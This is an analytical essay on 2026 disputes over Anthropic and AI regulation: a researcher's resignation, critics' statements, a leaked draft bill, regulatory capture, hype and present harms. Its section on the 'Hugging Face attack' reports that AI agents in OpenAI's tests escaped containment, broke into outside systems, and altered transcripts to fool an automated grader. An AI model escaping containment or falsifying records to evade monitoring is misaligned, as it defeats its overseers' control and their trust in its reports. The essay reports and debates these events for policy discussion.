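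Coxon told the public that his colleagues at Anthropic understood the stakes but were "locked in a race to get there first" because they believed nobody else would act responsibly. In his view, no company can responsibly build AI that surpasses humans without government intervention or a coordinated slowdown. He didn't accuse his colleagues of hypocrisy, and his criticism is harder for Anthropic to answer than that accusation would be, because it applies even if they are sincere.

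Resignations of this kind had happened before, but Nolan (2026) reports in *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are 'gambling with our lives'* that this was the first time important staff still at Anthropic had publicly endorsed such a warning. One of them, Hubinger, said the company was "trying its best". He and Coxon seem to agree that the danger is grave and that nobody has a plan for controlling superintelligence. They disagree about the very hard factual question of whether working at Anthropic makes a disaster less likely. They may also disagree about the ethical question of whether anyone should take part at such odds.

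Amodei told CNN that he agreed with Coxon more than he disagreed. But he called Anthropic a "most responsible player" and said that Coxon was criticising the industry rather than the company, Hindustan Times reports. This is hard to reconcile with what Coxon wrote about OpenAI and Anthropic: "Neither company is acting responsibly."

Texas Public Radio credits the resignation with prompting Amodei and other chief executives to call for a slowdown. If so, Coxon may have achieved more by leaving than he could have by staying. But Amodei gave other reasons in his essay, and people listened to Coxon partly because he had worked on frontier AI and former colleagues supported him. A safety movement with nobody inside the companies would have had less credible witnesses.

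### The statements before Anthropic's listing

On 18 November, the day before Anthropic's shares began trading, the Center for AI Safety published *The MisAnthropic Statement*. The signatories say that Anthropic warns about self-improving AI "yet races to build it first", uses its reputation for safety to win over investors, staff and the public, and has lobbied for rules that serve its own interests. They conclude that Anthropic "is not a safe AI company".

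The statement doesn't ask for a halt, which helps explain why its signatories include both the founders of the campaign group PauseAI and Guillaume Verdon, a prominent accelerationist. Mint's *Anthropic is not a safe AI company?* remarks on this alliance between people who want AI to advance more slowly and people who want it to advance faster. The signatures are good evidence that many people distrust Anthropic, but not that they all want development to stop. Exame's *'A Anthropic não é uma empresa de IA segura'* (2026) points out that the statement judges the company's conduct and is not a technical test of its models.

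The Future of Life Institute backed the statement the same day and went further. In *Leading figures condemn Anthropic for reckless race to recursive self-improvement* (2026), the institute's president, Anthony Aguirre, says Anthropic should immediately stop pursuing self-improvement and push for a law that makes its competitors stop too. The institute cites a leaked 2023 investor presentation that promised an "algorithm for AI self-teaching", and Anthropic's disclosure that Claude now writes more than 90% of its code. It also says Anthropic refused to support an earlier California safety bill until legislators had removed key provisions.

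Much of this is documented, including the weakening of Anthropic's pause clause. Max Tegmark's claim that Anthropic is "the most guilty" of all AI companies is harder to support, since even the joint statement says that Anthropic's rivals are racing too. The institute also quotes the joint statement in words that differ slightly from those on the statement's website, which is careless in a document that accuses a company of not meaning what it says.

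According to The National's *Anthropic IPO not worth 'risking lives of loved ones', petitioners say* (2026), Anthropic didn't immediately respond to a request for comment. It doesn't appear to have answered the statements directly, and Amodei's essay of 30 November is the closest thing to a reply. He accepts part of Aguirre's demand by asking for binding limits on self-improvement, but he rejects a halt, partly because he believes it is possible to build AI safely.

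The institute had already questioned the value of such support for restraint in its July index, complaining that companies would pause only if well-resourced developers in several countries all stopped together on verifiable terms. The companies hadn't said what would trigger a pause, what would end it or who would decide. Amodei's plan addresses some of this by giving the decisions to a regulator, but he hasn't proposed the levels at which the regulator should act.

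### Nathan Calvin's list

The campaigner Nathan Calvin made the most specific case that Anthropic's actions don't match its words. He listed nine things the company had done within about a year, and Amodei replied at length. The table is based on thezvi's account of the exchange. The last column is a judgement about the kind of disagreement each item involves.

| Calvin's charge | Amodei's reply | What they disagree about |
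|---|---|---|
| Anthropic is designing its own chips | Ordinary business, begun before his call for a slowdown | Acceptable risk |
| It has made computing deals worth $500 billion | The same | Acceptable risk |
| Claude "leads" 26% of its AI development tasks | The same | Acceptable risk |
| It spends heavily on computing to speed up AI research | The same | Acceptable risk |
| It dropped its promise to stop alone | The company needs flexibility | Partly fact: what rivals would do |
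| Its legal compliance framework is weaker than its main policy | The company needs flexibility | Acceptable risk: how far the law should bind it |
| It told Congress that misconfigured tests explained Claude's break-ins | It could have handled this better | Fact: why the models did it |
| It said "you can't do safety from second place" | It could have handled this better | Partly fact: whether leading helps |
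| It circulated a weak draft bill | It could have handled this better | Both |

Amodei's reply to the first four charges is only partly convincing. Anthropic had made these plans before he called for a slowdown in September, but it could have scaled them back afterwards. METR estimated that in October, development at the company was going roughly twice as fast as before.

Amodei also gave his own list of decisions that had lost Anthropic money or influence. It included the company's biological filters, the delay to Mythos, and its dispute with the American government in February, when it refused to let the Pentagon use its models without restrictions. He said Anthropic was the first frontier company to stop selling to firms under Chinese control, including those operating through other countries, and as far as he knew it was still the only one. He added that its support for export controls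 on chips had caused trouble with partners it depends on.

These were real sacrifices, and thezvi accepts that they were expensive. But most of them limit who can use Anthropic's models or slow down its Chinese competitors. Of the examples here, only the Mythos delay held back one of Anthropic's own models, and it delayed the release rather than the research. Calvin's list is mainly about how fast Anthropic is going, and the company could still be going too fast despite the sacrifices on Amodei's list.

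### The leaked draft bill

Calvin's last charge concerned a draft federal law that Anthropic had shared with a few congressional offices and which leaked in October 2026. Under the draft, the Commerce Department could ask a federal court to stop a company from developing, releasing or internally using a model. According to Exame's *Proposta da Anthropic para regular IA vira alvo de críticas* (2026), the department would have to show an imminent risk of death or serious injury to more than 50 people, or of more than $1 billion in damage. It would also have to explain why a milder measure wouldn't work. The law would replace state rules on disclosure, outside evaluation and incident reports.

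thezvi's *Leaked Anthropic Draft AI Regulatory Bill Is Unacceptable and Troubling* reproduces Calvin's argument that passing the bill would leave people less protected than they already were. The draft seemed to prevent states from suspending a dangerous model, while making it extremely hard for the federal government to do so. It also required the court to consider the harm to the developer, but did not require it to consider the harm from leaving the model running.

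The requirement for an imminent danger works badly for irreversible risks, because by the time anyone can prove that a catastrophe is imminent, it may be too late to prevent it. thezvi would let the government stop a model first and argue about it in court afterwards. That would protect the public better against a fast-moving disaster, but it would also give a president a powerful way to hurt a company he disliked. Charlie Bullock, of the policy group LawAI, suggested that the fear of such abuse might justify some of the draft's limits on emergency powers. The sudden order to suspend Fable 5 in June makes that fear easy to understand.

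Bullock first called the bill "pretty reasonable". He liked its requirement for auditors to work continuously and its better rules on their access to information. But the draft didn't require the government to license auditors, and he warned that they would compete for business by offering the cheapest and least troublesome audits.

The strongest evidence for Calvin's charge comes from Anthropic's own earlier proposals. In a June essay, Amodei wrote that the government should be able to block dangerous models, as Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026) reports. The policy framework Anthropic published with the essay said Congress shouldn't override state laws unless the federal rules were at least as strong as the framework's strongest measures. Alex Bores, the architect of New York's AI law, pointed out that the draft was weaker than the framework. By Anthropic's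 own standard, the draft shouldn't have overridden any state laws.

In a response reproduced by thezvi, Anthony Cimino, who leads Anthropic's federal lobbying, said the draft was an attempt to put existing proposals into legal language and didn't include everything the company wanted. He promised to revise the section on state laws and agreed that the standard for blocking a model "can't be so high that the power never gets used". He said the damage thresholds came from California law. He also noted that the draft would require companies to report a model that broke out of containment and got into outside systems. That requirement should cover an attack like the one on Hugging Face, but the government probably couldn't have used the bill to block the models involved, because the damage was far below the thresholds.

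Amodei's November essay, which calls for stronger federal powers and more freedom for the states, is much closer to what the critics wanted. Bullock called it "a very good essay", but by then he had become harsher about Anthropic. He said the draft was the only federal bill the company had supported and that it did none of the things Amodei now recommended. He predicted that Anthropic would keep opposing strong safety laws. To let the company prove him wrong, he proposed that somebody write the bill the essay describes and that Anthropic say publicly whether it supports it.

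## Does the middle position exaggerate the danger or serve the companies?

Bullock expects Anthropic to oppose strong safety laws, but David Sacks, formerly President Trump's AI adviser, accuses the company of wanting them in order to hold back its competitors. Sacks is one of many critics who object to the middle position without wanting a halt. Others say that the companies' warnings are advertising, that AI spreads too slowly to justify limits on models, or that talk of catastrophe distracts people from the harm AI already does.

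### Regulatory capture

In *Why AI Will Save the World*, Andreessen (2023) compares people who warn about AI to the supporters of Prohibition, America's ban on alcohol. The "Baptists" sincerely believed that drink was ruining society, while the "bootleggers" stood to get rich by selling it illegally. SiliconANGLE (2023) quotes his conclusion that the bootleggers tend to win and get "insulation from competition". Under this theory, the big companies will profit from the rules even if most safety advocates are sincere. But Fortune (2023) reports that his firm declined to give examples of AI bootleggers.

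*Anthropic Is Running a Strategy Based on Fear-Mongering* (Pietsch, 2025) reports that Sacks blamed Anthropic for a "state regulatory frenzy" that was damaging start-ups. *The Man Who Saw Through Anthropic Before The Rest Of The World* (Freedom Bunker, 2026) reports that in August 2026 he called proposals for government tests before release a "DMV for AI", a reference to the offices where American drivers queue for licences. A queue for tests would most delay the company with the newest model, so his comparison is a better argument against slow regulators than evidence of regulatory capture.

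Townhall's *Against AI Regulatory Capture* (2026) explains how capture could work. Audits are a fixed cost that a large company can absorb easily and a start-up can't. An audit programme costing $10 million a year would take 0.02% of revenue at a company with $50 billion, 2% at one with $500 million, and all of it at a start-up with $10 million. Y Combinator, the start-up investor that Garry Tan runs, organised a letter against California's SB 1047 in 2024 partly because of such burdens.

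Whether the argument applies to a law depends on whom the law covers. The table compares five sets of rules, including those The Decoder describes in Anthropic's June 2026 proposal.

| Rules | Developers covered | Status |
|---|---|---|
| California's SB 1047 | Those training models at a cost of more than $100 million | Vetoed in 2024 |
| California's SB 53, main duties | Those with more than $500 million in annual revenue | In force |
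| EU AI Act, rules for the most capable models | Generally those using more than 10²⁵ computing operations to train a model, whatever their revenue | In force |
| FRONTIER Act, licensed assessments | Those with more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI spending over three years | Bill |
| Anthropic's proposal | Those using more than 10²⁵ operations, if they also have $500 million in AI revenue or spend $1 billion a year on AI research | Proposal |

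The revenue thresholds protect most start-ups. Amodei told a critic in August 2026 that SB 53 completely exempts companies below its threshold. This slightly overstates the exemption. A company below it doesn't need to write and follow a safety framework, but if it trains a model using more than 10²⁶ operations, it still has to publish a report on the model and disclose serious incidents.

A threshold based only on computing protects start-ups much less than one based on revenue. If a chip does 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second and rents for $2 an hour, 10²⁵ operations cost about $14 million. A start-up could afford that before it had any revenue, so the critics' complaint applies more to the European rules than to the American ones. Companies just above a revenue threshold also have a fair complaint, since they face the same duties as rivals a hundred times their size.

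Most of the leading companies did not lobby for the rules, as they would be expected to if the rules served their interests. Anthropic was the only major lab to endorse SB 53, according to *Silicon Valley spooks the AI safety advocates*. AI Central's *Safety or Smoke and Mirrors?* reports that OpenAI opposed four other California bills until September 2026, when it changed its mind after the Hugging Face attack. OpenAI's president was also funding a campaign against strict regulation. The government's first improvised controls restricted the leading companies too. In June, soon after the order to suspend Anthropic's Fable 5, the White House told OpenAI not to release GPT-5.6 to the public yet. Hashim calls this a de facto licensing regime in *GPT-5.6 gets the Fable treatment*.

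Open-weight developers have a stronger case, which revenue thresholds don't address. However rich they are, they can't obey a rule that requires them to monitor users or withdraw a released model. Meta, which Townhall calls the competitor most exposed to regulation, made more than $60 billion in profit last year and could easily pay for audits, but a monitoring or withdrawal requirement would threaten its open models.

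thezvi, in *AI #179 Part 2*, argues that no law can let anybody publish any open model and also prevent the catastrophes such a model might cause. If the model is dangerous, stopping its release is the purpose of the law. If it isn't, the law removes a competitor for nothing. This part of the capture dispute is therefore really about how dangerous the models are.

Jeremy Howard, a co-founder of the research group fast.ai, argues in *AI Safety and the Age of Dislightenment* (2023) that even if AI models are dangerous, licensing them would create another danger by concentrating a very powerful technology in a few hands. Amodei replies that AI concentrates power anyway, because the best models need the most computing, and that open weights mostly shift power towards whoever owns the most chips. He says Anthropic tries to design rules that slow the leaders while letting others catch up, and he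 supports lighter tests for models behind the frontier. But he also wants open-weight models tested as they approach the frontier, which is when they would begin to take Anthropic's customers.

Sacks wants Anthropic and OpenAI to slow down without asking anyone. Townhall's *David Sacks Just Called Big AI’s Bluff* (2026) reproduces his post of 13 September, which says they have a duopoly and would face huge lawsuits if their products enabled a damaging cyberattack. Anthropic's six-week training delay shows that a company can do some of this alone. But Sacks also tells the two companies to "agree not to build" superintelligence, and antitrust law restricts agreements of this kind, in which dominant companies limit what they make. He nonetheless accuses them of only pretending to need relief from that law.

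Sacks also doubts that METR is independent. The American Conservative's *Dario Amodei's AI Cartel* says that METR gets part of its funding from Open Philanthropy, whose co-founder Karnofsky works at Anthropic and is married to its president. Such ties are a good reason for the government to choose the evaluators, or at least for companies to use several. But METR has still criticized Anthropic publicly. Two weeks before Anthropic's stock market listing, METR said that the company's risk report understated how fast the company's research was accelerating.

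### Warnings as advertising

Warning that AI might end the world can make it sound worth buying. In *AI Could Be Dangerous*, Kinzinger, a former Republican congressman, asks who benefits when Altman predicts that AI will eliminate huge amounts of human work. Kinzinger takes the danger seriously, but he says the message "tells every investor on earth that they cannot afford to miss this". The investor Michael Burry is harsher and calls the warnings "hype and puffery", according to Goble (2026) in *AI Guardrails Aren't Just About Safety. They're About Who Gets to Decide*.

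Alexander (2026), in *AI Safety Is Not A Corporate Plot*, replies that people with nothing to sell are just as worried. He cites a 2024 survey of 1,580 researchers, most of them academics, who had presented papers at major AI conferences. Over half put the chance of human extinction or similarly permanent disempowerment at 10% or more. Worried researchers may have been more likely to respond, so the true share could be lower, but it would have to be much lower for the concern to be a company invention. Alexander also points out that LeCun, the only one of the three researchers who shared the Turing Award who is not worried, runs a $3 billion AI company.

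Alexander's other main evidence is that the warnings are older than the companies. Amodei debated the risks of superintelligence with Yudkowsky and others in October 2013, when neither OpenAI nor Anthropic existed and he had no job in technology. In 2017, as an OpenAI employee, he said on a podcast that he hoped to get AI developers to cooperate on safety. The same year he hired an adviser, Page Hedley, who proposed a coalition of AI labs to avoid an arms race. Hedley recalls that Brockman kept asking how OpenAI could raise more money and win.

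This makes it very unlikely that Amodei invented his fears to sell Claude. It is much weaker evidence about Altman's motives, or about how a company uses a sincere belief. A marketing department can choose when to publicise a frightening test result even if the scientists who ran the test are sincerely frightened, and sincere fears can still be mistaken.

A company's interest in warning about AI makes its warning weaker evidence of danger, but not evidence against the danger. Suppose, for illustration, that a reader thinks there is a 10% chance that the danger is serious. Suppose also that an AI company would warn about it 90% of the time if it were serious and 60% of the time if it weren't, because warnings attract investors. Hearing the warning should raise the reader's estimate to only about 14%. If an independent academic would warn 60% of the time when the danger is serious and 15% of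 the time when it isn't, the same warning from the academic should raise the estimate from 10% to about 31%.

Critics also cite a past warning that looks overdone. The Blaze's *America doesn’t need Dario Amodei’s permission to build* (2026) recalls that OpenAI withheld the full version of GPT-2 in 2019, when Amodei was its research director, for fear of fake news, impersonation and spam. The model now looks primitive. OpenAI released it nine months later, after finding no strong evidence of misuse. The episode is a fair reason to demand evidence for each new warning. But OpenAI feared these kinds of misuse rather than extinction, and it reversed its cautious decision once it had learned more.

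Alexander's evidence doesn't settle what effect the warnings have, and they may well raise a company's value whether or not anybody meant them to. The Gradient's *The Artificiality of Alignment* argues that work on making models behave is in practice work on a product people will pay for, so safety and sales can be hard to separate. But fear also hurts the companies. Kinzinger blames the industry's warnings for much of the public backlash against data centres, and Townhall cites a CNBC report that Anthropic's listing documents would name a backlash against AI as a risk to investors.

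### AI as a normal technology

In their April 2025 essay *AI as Normal Technology*, Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue, without needing to accuse anybody of bad faith, that inventing an AI method, turning it into products and getting people to use them are separate processes, and that the last is slow. Factories took about four decades to gain much from electricity, because owners had to redesign their buildings and working methods around it. Narayanan and Kapoor cite a 2024 survey in which about 40% of American adults had used generative AI, but it helped with at most 3.5% of working hours.

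"AI as Normal Technology" distinguishes what an AI system can do from the power people give it. A very capable system can't run a power station unless somebody connects it to the controls, and companies and regulators have good reasons not to connect an unreliable one. The paper therefore argues that most safety work should go into ordinary safeguards such as monitoring, limited permissions and automatic shutdown.

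They argue against relying on limits inside models because a model rarely has the context. If a user asks for a persuasive email, the model can't distinguish marketing from fraud, but the recipient's email filter can check the sender and the links. They prefer resilience, which means making society better at absorbing attacks and recovering from them. Restricting who may have powerful models would be hard to enforce as training gets cheaper. It would also leave everyone dependent on a few companies, so one failure could affect everyone.

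Narayanan and Kapoor later made clear that "normal" doesn't mean harmless or predictable. *AI 2027* describes a scenario in which superintelligence could lead to human extinction, and in November 2025 its authors published a joint essay with Narayanan and Kapoor on where they agreed. Both sides accepted that AI able to do nearly everything people can would not be a normal technology if it arrived and came into use soon. They also agreed that companies should be transparent, that outsiders should audit them and that AI shouldn't control critical systems. Those measures make up a large part of the middle position, so the two sides disagree mainly about thresholds, pauses and limits on release.

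The Hugging Face attack can support their view. AI Central reports that OpenAI had deliberately disabled safety systems for the test. Dan Guido, of the security firm Trail of Bits, called it "a containment failure with the safeties turned off". Better isolation might have prevented the attack, a conclusion that doesn't depend on a theory of superintelligence. AI Central complains that the audits and evaluators proposed afterwards don't deal with this engineering problem.

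However, the attack began in OpenAI's own tests, so it did not depend on AI spreading through society. According to The American Conservative, the agents coordinated through a shared software repository and then altered transcripts of their activity to fool the automated grader. Email filters and cautious hospitals can't protect people from a system that its developer has failed to contain.

Slow adoption also restrains some users much more than others. Suppose researchers need two years to develop a new hacking ability, and a hospital then takes ten years to adopt the same technology for defence. If AI doubles the speed of research, the hospital is ready after 11 years instead of 12, which hardly matters. A criminal group that needs only a month to adopt the technology is ready after 13 months instead of 25. METR's finding that research at Anthropic has roughly doubled in speed is therefore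 weak evidence of how fast AI will change hospitals, but better evidence of how quickly attackers might get new tools.

The Mythos case suggests that resilience and limits on models can work together. While Anthropic held its model back, other companies had time to repair their software, as Narayanan and Kapoor would recommend. Holding a model back helps only until others build similar ones, but even a temporary delay is useful because resilience takes time to build. No AI catastrophe has occurred so far in 2026, which fits the normal-technology view but doesn't rule out a worse event from stronger models.

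### Harms that are already here

Timnit Gebru co-led Google's ethical AI team until 2020, when she left in a dispute over a paper about the faults of large language models, as Texas Public Radio recounts. In March 2023 she and three of her co-authors responded to the open letter calling for a six-month pause. They said the real harms came from companies using AI now: exploiting workers, taking people's data, spreading synthetic media that reproduces prejudice, and concentrating power. They wanted laws that made companies disclose their training data and answer for what their products do. They thought talk of imagined "powerful digital minds" drew attention away from the people responsible.

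Company safety frameworks do mostly ignore these harms. None of the seven frameworks compared earlier lists bias, surveillance or working conditions among its main risks. Anthropic's August risk report discussed the contractors who rate its models because the weapons filters on their platforms had failed, whereas Gebru would probably have asked about the contractors' pay.

Companies reply that they deal with such harms elsewhere. The White House commitments of 2023 included research on bias and privacy, and developers' usage policies forbid many abusive uses. Anthropic's *Policy on the AI Exponential* would leave child safety and consumer protection to the states. Axios reports that the company has also proposed wage insurance and a larger safety net for workers who lose out to AI. These measures make sense for some of the problems, but they are weaker than a threshold tied to release. No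 company has promised to withhold a model if a test finds it discriminates against job applicants by more than a stated amount, although such discrimination would be easier to measure than help with a biological weapon.

The best direct evidence suggests that attention to catastrophe doesn't reduce the public's attention to present harms. In 2025 Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi, of the University of Zurich, published experiments with more than 10,000 people in the United States and Britain. Participants who read a few headlines about AI as a catastrophic threat became more worried about catastrophe but no less worried about immediate harms, which concerned people more in every group. The study can't show the effect of years of news coverage, or whether attention to catastrophe diverts legislators' limited time and companies' limited research budgets from present harms.

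Politics in 2026 also suggests that people's concern about AI is not in fixed supply. On ChinaTalk's *ModelTalk*, the writer Jasmine Sun described how anger about data centres and distrust of AI companies merged with fears about agents escaping control. That September, Sanders and the former Trump strategist Steve Bannon appeared at the same conference to demand restrictions. Bannon is among the figures on the right who worry about jobs and child safety, while Sanders also wants a permanent ban on superintelligence.

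Two years earlier, Arnold and Toner (2024), in *AI Regulation’s Champions Can Seize Common Ground—or Be Swept Aside*, had argued that the two camps were mostly helping industry lobbyists by fighting each other. They listed policies that would serve both, including independent audits, public tracking of incidents, better ways to measure AI systems and clear legal liability. The camps' needs overlap only partly, however. A government office could log a wrongful arrest and an escaped AI agent in the same database, but an auditor who is good at testing weapons filters may know nothing about discrimination in hiring, so somebody would still have to decide which audit to pay for first.

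Some critics who focus on present harms also risk giving up on rules. Oldenburg and Papyshev find that some of this scholarship treats the harms as so deeply rooted that reform looks futile. Gebru's 2023 demands for disclosure rules and liability are not fatalistic, since both are ordinary reforms.

### Which criticisms can be true together

Regulatory capture can happen even if the danger is real. The Dossier's *AI Doomers Don't Want to Stop AI. They Want to Control It* accepts that most people who warn about AI are sincere, but accuses them of wanting to control it. A reader could therefore believe everything Anthropic says about biological weapons and still oppose its draft bill because the bill would favour large companies.

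The normal-technology view fits the milder hype criticism, that companies sincerely believe in the danger but exaggerate it. It contradicts the catastrophists, who think the danger is close and the middle position much too weak. Supporters of either view can doubt that safety frameworks work, but evidence that AI will stay controllable for decades would support Narayanan and Kapoor and undermine the case for an immediate halt. The claim that companies invented the danger is also hard to reconcile with Howard's fear of leaving such a powerful technology to a few of them.

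Gebru's complaint about present harms is compatible with almost any forecast of AI progress. A hiring program can discriminate today whether superintelligence is five years away or impossible. Only the stronger claim that catastrophic risk deserves no attention conflicts with the catastrophists' position. Gebru and Sacks both distrust the power of the leading AI companies, but they would struggle to agree on a law. She wants mandatory disclosure, which would be a fixed cost for small companies, while he would rely much more on customers and product liability.

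The capture critics also disagree about whether the leaders need protection. Sacks cites the companies' claim that their lead is widening because AI is speeding up their research. Townhall says that open models are only about four months behind and will catch up unless the government stops them. If the lead is widening, Anthropic hardly needs a law to keep start-ups away, but if it is closing, Anthropic has much more to gain from one. A closing lead would also mean that the two companies Sacks tells to slow down on their own would soon lose it if they did.
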